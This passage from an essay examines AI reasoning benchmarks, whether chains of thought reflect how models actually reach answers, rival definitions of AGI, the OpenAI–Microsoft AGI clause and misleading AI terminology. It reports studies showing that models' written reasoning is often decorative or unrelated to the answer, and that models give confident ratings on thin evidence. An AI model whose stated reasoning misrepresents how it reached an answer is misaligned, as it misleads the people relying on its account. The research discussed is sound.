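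Utsho and colleagues' results are more useful as a record of how unevenly the models performed. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded and the other four models failed. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved logic puzzles up to the sixth level, while most of the others failed from the third level on. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro also did much better than the rest on the river-crossing puzzle. Only GPT-5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 solved the easiest Sudoku, and no model solved a harder one. The researchers counted an answer as a "collapse" if their program couldn't read it or the model used up its token budget, so the study doesn't fully separate bad reasoning from bad formatting or too few tokens.

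### Newer models, with and without code

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete and added, "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue." He gave no figures, and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. He may be right about the puzzles, but no one seems to have published a re-run of them on GPT-5.5 or a later model.

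*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests later models on a different task, discovering a hidden rule. The model receives 32 rows of zeros and ones, each with a result of 0 or 1. Each row contains an on/off switch for every rule, plus 12 other bits. A rule that is switched on flips the result if three particular bits among the 12 are all 1. With the earlier rules already known, the model has to find the next one. For each row it must work out how often the known rules flip the result, undo those flips, and then find the three bits that explain what is left. There are 220 possible sets of three, so a random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

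The number of known rules determines the amount of work. With 127 rules, about half are switched on in a typical row, so the model has to check roughly 2,000 cases across the 32 rows. A mistake about one rule reverses that row's result. The rules are random, so the model can't have seen the solution before.

| Known rules | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
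|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures in the last row were server errors. When the two models could write and run code, they solved nearly everything. Without code, they showed the same collapse that Shojaee and colleagues found in 2025, though the task was different and both models are newer than the one Bubeck named. This makes it unlikely that one quirk of old models explains every such failure, but it doesn't refute Bubeck, who was talking about Apple's puzzles.

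Koplow and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from running the code or from having a good plan. They let two smaller models solve one step with code, left the successful program and its output in the context, and then removed the ability to run code. On the next step the models got at most 0.4% right, even with three chances to revise their answers. The correct program didn't help them, much as a written method didn't help the models in Apple's study. These models can state a procedure that they can't reliably carry out. Developers can give a model an interpreter to carry out the procedure, so anyone making a claim about what a model can do should specify whether it had one.

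### Does the chain of thought do the work?

Puzzle scores don't show how a model arrives at its answers. Subbarao Kambhampati's group studied this in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) by training small networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One network was trained only on the mazes and their solutions. A second was also given a correct record of how a standard search algorithm, A*, had explored each maze. A third was given the same records, shuffled so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

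On new mazes of the same type, the first network found a valid path 10.0% of the time, the second 79.9% and the third 83.3%. The third network's written searches were never valid, because it had learned to write out a search of an unrelated maze before giving the right path. On some other types of maze, it was much more accurate than the second network. Further training by reinforcement learning also raised the accuracy of networks trained on correct records, but in one case the share of right answers that came with a valid search fell from 81% to 43%.

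The group changed the training data, and each network then produced its own text. Accounts of this experiment sometimes wrongly suggest that the group replaced the chain of thought of a working model. The result shows that intermediate text can improve answers a great deal even when its apparent meaning has nothing to do with the problem, but it doesn't show that the text is meaningless in every model. These networks had about 380 million connections and were trained only on mazes, although the group reports largely consistent results after retraining an existing model with 8 billion.

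The maze results are strong evidence against the common inference that a model reasons by the steps in its chain of thought because those steps read like reasoning. They fit with an earlier experiment, from 2024, in which researchers at New York University found that rows of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Wei and colleagues had tried dots in 2022 and found no benefit, but they had only prompted their models, not trained them to use the dots. The network can do extra calculation while it outputs dots, though it may need training first.

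For larger models, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a chain matters. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer at once, and recorded how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is the average of the two effects:

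score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|).

Suppose that changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 89% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30% to 10% when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.105. The model hardly needed this step when the earlier ones were intact, but relied on it more when they were not. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less.

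On a benchmark of competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. All three are open models, which anyone can download. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps hardly reduced accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues then trained a smaller model on shortened chains. It kept its accuracy of 88% while its average chain fell from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third, although the paper's abstract gives 66%.

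"Decorative" is a stronger word than the measurement supports. A step that doesn't change the answer may still be a real check, as when someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total. A step may also have little effect because the model notices the altered number and ignores it. In some of the examples, though, a model output a correct check of its own work and then gave a wrong answer that contradicted it. In others, it followed the check and corrected itself. Both kinds of step can occur in the same chain and look alike, so a reader can't tell from the text which ones the answer depended on. Many steps in the experiment did affect the answer, which counts against calling the whole chain decorative.

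In *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), Kambhampati's group accepts that intermediate text makes models more accurate but objects to calling it thinking. They argue that when a model outputs "aha", nothing changes inside it except that its context is one token longer. This argument is a little hasty, because a longer context changes every later prediction, and researchers can measure the effect of a word like "aha". The group's warning that readable steps give users false confidence is more convincing. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted whether reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought.

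### Shortcuts in visual puzzles

A model can also get the right answer by a rule that nobody intended. Melanie Mitchell's group tested reasoning models on visual analogy puzzles. The models did very well, but the group found that the models could do so with "surface-level 'shortcuts'", according to Quanta Magazine.

For example, a puzzle might show three pairs of pictures, before and after a change that removes every shape except the tallest. The solver has to apply the same change to a new picture. If the tallest shape happens to be red in all three examples, "keep the red shape" fits them as well as "keep the tallest shape". A solver using the wrong rule still gets full marks whenever the tallest shape in the new picture is also red.

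This weakens the score as evidence that the model learned a general procedure. It does less to weaken the claim that the model made an inference, since finding any rule that fits three examples takes some inference. People also pick up accidental patterns. As with the next-train rule in the railway puzzles, the shortcut can be detected only by a test in which it gives a different answer from the intended rule.

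### Proofs that nobody had found before

The best evidence of reasoning models' ability comes from mathematics. In 2025, reasoning models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of AI, wrote with Ernest Davis that year that even very successful mathematicians may mention a gold medal on their CVs for life. The problems are new each year, so the models can't have recited the solutions, although their training data may have included many similar problems.

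The unit distance problem was much harder, because no one knew the answer. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form at most five such pairs, as the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Mathematicians had worked on the general problem since 1946, and OpenAI's model solved it in one shot in May 2026. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model had worked without Lean, a program that checks proofs. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao also used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems in several branches of mathematics. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, came in November 2026.

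These results settle the question of task success, at least in mathematics. The proofs are also chains of valid steps, and a model that finds one for an open problem has at some point produced those steps or equivalent ones. It is less clear whether the model found them in the order its text presents them. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI published a summary of the chain of thought that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. Before counting an AI-assisted proof as evidence of what a model can do alone, one also has to know which ideas came from people.

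Famous proofs are weaker evidence of a general procedure than they seem, because they show that a model can solve a very hard problem but not how often it fails at problems of the same difficulty.

### How both sets of results can be true

Koplow and colleagues, whose paper describes the collapse of two leading models, also cite a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI reported in September 2026 as a sign that models have some capacity to reason beyond their training. These findings are compatible because a model needs to find a proof only once, and a mathematician or a checking program can discard the failed attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 200 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 98% of the time. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, a single wrong move in a thousand spoils the answer.

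Repeated attempts don't explain a proof found in a single try, but the two tasks also require different abilities. A proof mostly requires good ideas, and its author can go back and repair a weak step. The long puzzles need no new ideas after the first few moves, but they require thousands of small operations without a mistake. Most mathematicians would do badly at that without paper, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason. But such mistakes would matter to an employer who wanted error-free bookkeeping.

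The experiments on chains of thought are compatible with the proofs for another reason. They concern how a model reaches its answers and whether its text accurately describes that process. A model can prove a theorem and still output many steps that had no effect on the result.

Evidence of failures can also become outdated. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* describes how GPT-4 struggled with questions young children can answer about other people's false beliefs. Later models such as o1-mini solved many standard versions but were still unreliable when researchers made small changes to the questions. Since o1-mini is itself more than two years old, both findings are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The experiments in this section have had better follow-up, though it is uneven.

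| Earlier finding | Later test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse on the Tower of Hanoi (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025; GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and others in 2026 | Still present, at sizes that vary by model; no known re-run on GPT-5.5 or later |
| Failure to cross the river (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases; GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in 2026 | Much better, with some small cases still hard |
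| Collapse on long calculations without tools, in small models | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | Still present, but at greater length; nearly gone with code |
| Irrelevant training records work as well as correct ones (2025) | An existing model with 8 billion connections | Largely the same; no known test on a leading model |
| Surface shortcuts in visual puzzles | None known on the latest models | Open |

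Outsiders can't repeat the measurements of Zhao and colleagues on the strongest commercial models because the companies don't release the raw chains of thought. OpenAI has kept those of its reasoning models from the public since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy.

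## What counts as AGI, and who decides?

Some models can prove open conjectures but make mistakes in long routine calculations. Whether this means AGI has arrived depends on which abilities count, and researchers have never agreed on that.

The term AGI started as an idea for a book title, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). In 2001, a group of researchers was planning a book about machines with the full range of human mental abilities. They felt that "artificial intelligence" had come to mean anything from a chess program to a spam filter, so they needed another name. They had rejected "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence" when Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Around 2005 the group learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used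 the phrase in 1997, in a paper on military technology. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain, reason with general knowledge and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. His definition covers both how a system thinks and what work it can do, while most later definitions cover only one of the two.

### Better than people at most paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wu Jiangfeng (吴绛枫, 2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, points out that this definition makes output the standard and doesn't require consciousness, emotions or human-like thought.

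The charter doesn't specify which people the system has to outperform, or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. If an economy consisted of 60 hours a week of data entry at $20 an hour and 40 hours of surgery at $200 an hour, a program that beat people only at data entry would outperform them at 60% of the work by hours but 13% by wages.

The value of work also changes once a machine can do it. If the program makes data entry almost free, nobody pays $20 an hour for it any more, and it stops counting as valuable work. Only work the program can't do still counts, so a system could keep improving and never qualify as AGI. A dated list of jobs would solve this problem, but the charter doesn't include one.

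People also misstate the definition. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's AGI as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. OpenAI's charter also includes work such as plumbing and nursing, which the word "cognitive" excludes, and it requires a system to outperform people, not just equal them.

### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, left work out and defined intelligence itself, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

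Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

π is the agent. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that could simulate it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

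Suppose there were only three environments, with lengths of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that is perfect in the simplest one and useless in the others scores 0.125. An agent that gets half marks in the simplest one and full marks in the others scores about 0.095. The specialist scores higher, although most people would call the other agent more general.

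Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link they draw between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this justification. The objection matters in practice because the environments people care about are complex. Any program that simulated a hospital would be very long, so success in that environment would add almost nothing to the score.

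There is also no general way to compute K, which makes a practical test difficult to build, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They settled for running simple agents on randomly generated programs. Even an exact score wouldn't show whether a system was AGI, because Legg and Hutter set no threshold for general intelligence and nobody knows what a person would score.

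### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet, who was then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Very roughly,

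intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Two people who know the same amount about cards might reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 1,000. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. A chess engine that has played millions of games against itself plays superbly but rates poorly on learning efficiency.

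The definition gives no credit for existing skills, so a newborn with a remarkable gift for learning could outrank an experienced doctor. It is also hard to apply to language models, because estimating the fraction's denominator requires knowing exactly what was in the training data, and nobody outside the companies does. ARC Prize, an organisation that Chollet co-founded, avoids this problem by using puzzles and games that the model shouldn't have seen. Its ARC-AGI-3 test counts how many actions a system needs to master an unfamiliar game. This is a reasonable measure of learning on the spot, but it ignores the enormous amount of text the model was trained on.

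### Levels and cognitive profiles

In the 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris graded AI systems on a grid of performance and generality, instead of asking only whether a system is AGI or not. An "emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system can reach a high level in one narrow field. The grid classes the Go program AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso, according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). To count as AGI at a given level, a system has to reach that level across a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. According to *AGI Defined*, Morris and her colleagues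 rated the leading models of the time "emerging AGI".

A company that claims "competent AGI" has at least committed to a comparison with skilled adults. But Morris's group didn't fix the list of tasks, so two testers could choose different ones and give the same system different levels.

Google DeepMind began to fill this gap with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which divides human cognition into ten faculties that an AGI should be able to match. The result is a profile with a separate comparison for each faculty. Some faculties lacked tests. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in March, they also launched a public contest to build evaluations for it.

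### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already gone further and published scores. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model psychologists built from a century of data on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities has a weight of 10%, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI.

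| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip under constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Updating a list, following a film | 2% | 4% |
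| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Finding facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Mentally rotating a shape | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reaction time, drawing circles with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The ten abilities come from an existing theory of human intelligence, so a company can't quietly drop one after its model does badly on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival definitions, credits the definition for this, but finds that it excludes independent action and leaves open whether it is enough for a model to succeed when prompted.

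The total depends on the weights. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would get about 52%, and if mathematics counted double, it would get 61%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the simple average because it lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because its memory storage score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, warning that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores.

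Their threshold is also higher than their definition suggests. The definition refers to a well-educated adult, but they explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area on the list, which takes more than a college degree. Many well-educated adults can't solve an integral or name the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, so they would score below 100%.

Anyone can grade an AI system, since Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and let testers pick the best available questions. Letting testers choose makes the test harder to train for, but different graders can reach different totals. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

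### One model against six definitions

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good test case because many of its results are public. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, but the published results on professional work are for GPT-6 Astra.

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not on present evidence | It scored 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on one of office workflows |
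| Legg and Hutter's formula | Undecidable | Nobody can compute the score, and the scale has no threshold for AGI |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Undecidable | It used fewer actions than the human baseline in new games, but that is one kind of task and there is no threshold |
| *Levels of AGI* | "Emerging", yes; "competent", undecidable | There is no agreed list of tasks |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Undecidable | There is no known full profile with human comparisons |
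| Ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | There is no published score, but the model doesn't carry over what it learns from one task to the next |

The scores in the first row come from Wu, who gives no human results for comparison, so a defender of Astra could argue that people might do no better. But there is other evidence against the claim. Huxiu reports that Astra can work on its own for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%, which few employers would call highly autonomous. Astra's result on unfamiliar games comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and ARC Prize did not claim that the model was AGI.

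The last row depends on whether the harness counts as part of the model. A product can save notes about a user and add them to the context the next day, which would pass some of the memory tests. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a long context or a search tool as a workaround that hides a missing ability. That is fair if the aim is to understand the model, but an employer would still say that an employee who uses good notes remembers a meeting.

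Anyone can define AGI, and the consultancy Forrester did so in August 2025, describing it as software that pursues goals on its own across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concluded that Astra had reached "competent AGI", the first of the firm's four stages. To its credit, Forrester had published its criteria a year in advance. However, a system at that stage only has to work within a specific domain and under close supervision, so it needs neither the generality nor the autonomy that the term usually implies. *Levels of AGI* uses "competent AGI" for a far more demanding standard, and a reader who sees both uses could easily think that Google DeepMind's standard had been reached too.

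### The case that AGI is already here

Most of the undecidable verdicts come from missing thresholds and task lists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues think people can reach a conclusion despite such gaps. Their essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, appeared in Nature in February 2026, seven months before Astra.

Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, the ability to do everything, or surpassing the rest of humanity, since no human meets those conditions. A machine doesn't have to resemble us either. They say we should judge machines as we judge people, by talking to them and seeing what they can do, because we never inspect people's brains before crediting them with general intelligence.

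Chen and colleagues propose three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises. The lowest tier requires adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, but hardly any person has made one, so general intelligence can't depend on reaching this tier. Chen and colleagues say that leading language models have reached the first two tiers. "We have artificial systems that are generally intelligent," they conclude in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

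The demand for equal standards is fair, and later mathematical results have made the expert tier harder to dispute. But the argument's comparison with people is a weak point. When a student wins an olympiad medal, we can safely assume that she also remembers what happened yesterday and can learn her way around a new office. These abilities nearly always occur together in people, so we can infer the rest from a few tests. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage. If a system with a profile like that wins a gold medal, the medal is excellent evidence of its mathematical ability, but we can infer little from it about the system's other abilities.

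Chen and colleagues could reply that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent. It would be strange to deny that, and the example shows that memory storage isn't essential to general intelligence in the everyday sense.

But the same person couldn't hold most jobs without a lot of help, so a system like her wouldn't meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. Their essay is a good argument that some machines have general intelligence in an ordinary sense of the phrase, but it doesn't establish that those machines could do most of the world's work, which is what many readers take AGI to mean.

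### The reply that this redefines the term

Nature also published a short response by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by changing what AGI has historically meant. They say the original standards were robust performance across environments, reliable generalisation to new situations, and the independent pursuit of goals. They find no evidence that any system has met these standards.

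The historical part of this reply is weak. Gubrud's 1997 definition already included usefulness in industry and war, so an economic reading of AGI is not new. One of the reply's main objections to Chen and colleagues is that they judge intelligence by behaviour, yet the reply itself relies on Legg and Hutter, whose formula depends only on the rewards an agent collects, not on how it collects them. Marcus also co-authored the ten-ability definition, which doesn't require a system to pursue goals independently.

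Quattrociocchi and colleagues use pigeons to illustrate their complaint about behavioural evidence. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they hadn't seen before. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons have a flexible grasp of abstract ideas, but we know they don't because they fail at other things. A wider range of behavioural tests is enough to show a pigeon's limits without examining its brain.

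In a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources, the two often gave the same final ratings. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers. Agreement on the easy part of the task hid this difference, which would matter a lot to anyone who relied on the ratings. This supports the paper's argument that success on benchmarks, even many of them, isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

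Their economic evidence is less useful. They cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and surveys in which few companies report large returns. Those figures reflect how fast companies adopt a technology as well as what it can do. They also reject economic definitions of AGI, which makes it odd to use slow economic effects as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived.

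Some of their factual claims have dated quickly. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks. They also played down AI proofs of open problems, saying the models had quickly recombined known techniques to answer questions that may have been obscure rather than hard, but the unit distance problem was not obscure. Their objection about reliability has held up better. Astra's drop from 12 hours to 70 minutes when it has to succeed four times out of five is the kind of weakness they had in mind.

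Much of the disagreement would disappear if both sides used separate words for intelligence and for fitness to work unsupervised. Chen and colleagues can be right that models have broad, human-level intelligence even if, as their critics argue, nobody should leave those models to run a business unsupervised.

### Proposals to drop AGI as a goal

Some researchers would rather stop arguing over the definition. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, contend that the term creates an illusion of agreement. People who mean different things by AGI can all say they are working towards it without specifying what would count as failure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that any definition contains value judgments, such as whether caring for a patient matters as much as solving equations, and that a single technical-sounding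 goal hides these judgments from the people they affect. They recommend several more specific goals, chosen by a wider group of people.

A vague term like AGI can help to inspire research but may still be useless for deciding whether that research has succeeded. Legg's group wanted a name for machines that could do more than one thing, at a time when most of the field worked on narrow programs, and general-purpose models did eventually appear.

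Policymakers can use more specific terms than AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the term but distinguish it from several other kinds of AI, which they define by what the system could bring about. A "pandemic AI" could design and produce a dangerous new pathogen, a "recursive AI" could carry out all of AI research without human help, and a "replacement AI" could do almost every task better and more cheaply than people. They note that some of these might arrive before AGI. A government worried about engineered viruses would therefore gain nothing by waiting for somebody to declare AGI.

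In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AGI to have no moment like the first atomic bomb explosion, which left no doubt that the bomb worked. This is because a capable model changes the economy only after companies have built products with it, reorganised their work and dealt with the law, which can take decades. On this view, a declaration of AGI would be of very little use to businesses and governments in deciding what to do next.

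They are probably right about hospitals and law firms. Their argument is weaker for AI research, where the developers are also the users and can adopt a new model the day it is ready. If a system could do that research alone, progress might speed up long before the rest of the economy had adjusted. That would be a milestone, although "recursive AI" describes it better than "AGI".

OpenAI has moved some way towards the same position. In a March 2025 post quoted by The Decoder, it wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, and that the first AGI would be "just one point" in a series of increasingly useful systems. In August 2025, Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". The company's April 2026 statement of principles gave AGI less weight than its charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

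### The contract that depended on AGI

While Altman was playing down the word, a lot of money depended on it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, in a deal that OpenAI (2019) presented as support for building AGI. Microsoft would help sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

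The contract stayed secret until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The Verge reported that it defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The commercial agreement therefore had the same gaps as the charter. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early.

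In December 2024, The Information reported that a later agreement, from 2023, added a financial condition. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit until 2029.

Many people found it absurd to define intelligence by profit, and they were right. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, and a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away might earn nothing. The profit test makes more sense as a contract term, because Microsoft wanted to be sure of its return before it lost its rights. Similarly, most countries let people vote at 18 without claiming that political judgment develops at that age. Even so, the test was less exact than it looked, because a system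 only needed the "ability" to generate the money, and the two companies could have disagreed about that for years.

The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025. From then on, OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several things depended on the panel's decision:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
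- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 regardless, and would include models developed after AGI.

OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, so it made sense to add an independent expert panel. But the announcement named no experts and gave no test for them to apply. A panel can settle who decides while leaving the term undefined. Courts regularly rule on vague terms such as "reasonable care", but they can rely on centuries of earlier cases, and the panel would have had none.

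There is no public record that it ever ruled on a case. In February 2026 the two companies said the contractual definition and the procedure were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI announced new terms under which it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. GeekWire cited a report that put the cap at $38 billion. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded from the new wording that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge read it the same way.

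OpenAI and Microsoft gave up on defining AGI and replaced a judgment about intelligence with a date and a cap. This suggests that the charter's wording was too loose to decide who owed whom money, but not that AGI has no meaning. The companies never publicly tried a detailed test like the ten-ability score, so it is unproven that such a test would fail as a contract term. They also had commercial reasons for a new deal. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers, and Microsoft gained a more predictable income.

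The end of the clause made it much easier to announce AGI, because payments and licences no longer depended on the announcement. According to Huxiu, when reporters asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in September 2026 whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept. He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but left it to users to decide whether the new model qualified.

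## How can a vague word raise expectations without a false statement?

"Reasoning" and "AGI" have no agreed definitions, so a company can use either term without saying anything clearly false. Readers may still expect far more than the company has shown.

Suppose a firm advertises software that "understands" contracts. In the manual, the firm defines understanding a clause as sorting it into the right one of 40 types, such as rent, repairs or notice. A lawyer who reads the manual expects a sorting program. A landlord who reads only the advertisement expects a warning if a clause lets his tenant leave without notice. He buys the software, which correctly files such a clause under "notice" but doesn't warn him, and the tenant leaves. When he complains, the firm replies that the software understood the clause as the manual defines the word.

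Everything the firm said is true in the manual's sense of the word. The landlord relied on the everyday sense, which the firm never promised in writing and can deny having meant. A word can raise expectations this way if it has both a narrow sense and a richer one, if some readers know only the richer sense, and if the speaker gains from their reading but can claim the narrow one when someone objects.

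*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes how words used about AI can raise expectations without a false statement. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings, as "paper" can mean a material or an article printed on it. Most polysemy is innocent, but it becomes strategic when the speaker benefits from one meaning and can fall back on another. The paper coins the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, so that the speaker can deny having meant it.

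This can happen without anyone lying. The firm's engineers may have picked "understand" years ago as shorthand, and its sales staff may sincerely believe the advertisement. LaCroix and colleagues therefore don't require an intention to deceive; it is enough that the misreading is foreseeable and that institutions reward the ambiguous word. They still hold people responsible, because someone chose a familiar word with rich associations when a new one was available.

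### "Reasoning", "agent" and "hallucination"

One of their examples is the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting. Its title states that the method "elicits reasoning", although Wei and colleagues left open in the text whether the network reasons. People who see only the title miss this caveat, which a specialist would find by reading to the end. The caveat got lost as the word spread. LaCroix and colleagues recount that the technical reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 linked chains of thought to better "reasoning capabilities". The Qwen3 model has a setting called "enable thinking", which makes it output longer intermediate text.

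The title also has an innocent explanation. Researchers already called word problems and logic puzzles "reasoning tasks", so a colleague could take it to mean that the method raises scores on such tasks, which it did. Wei and colleagues also stated their caveat in the same paper.

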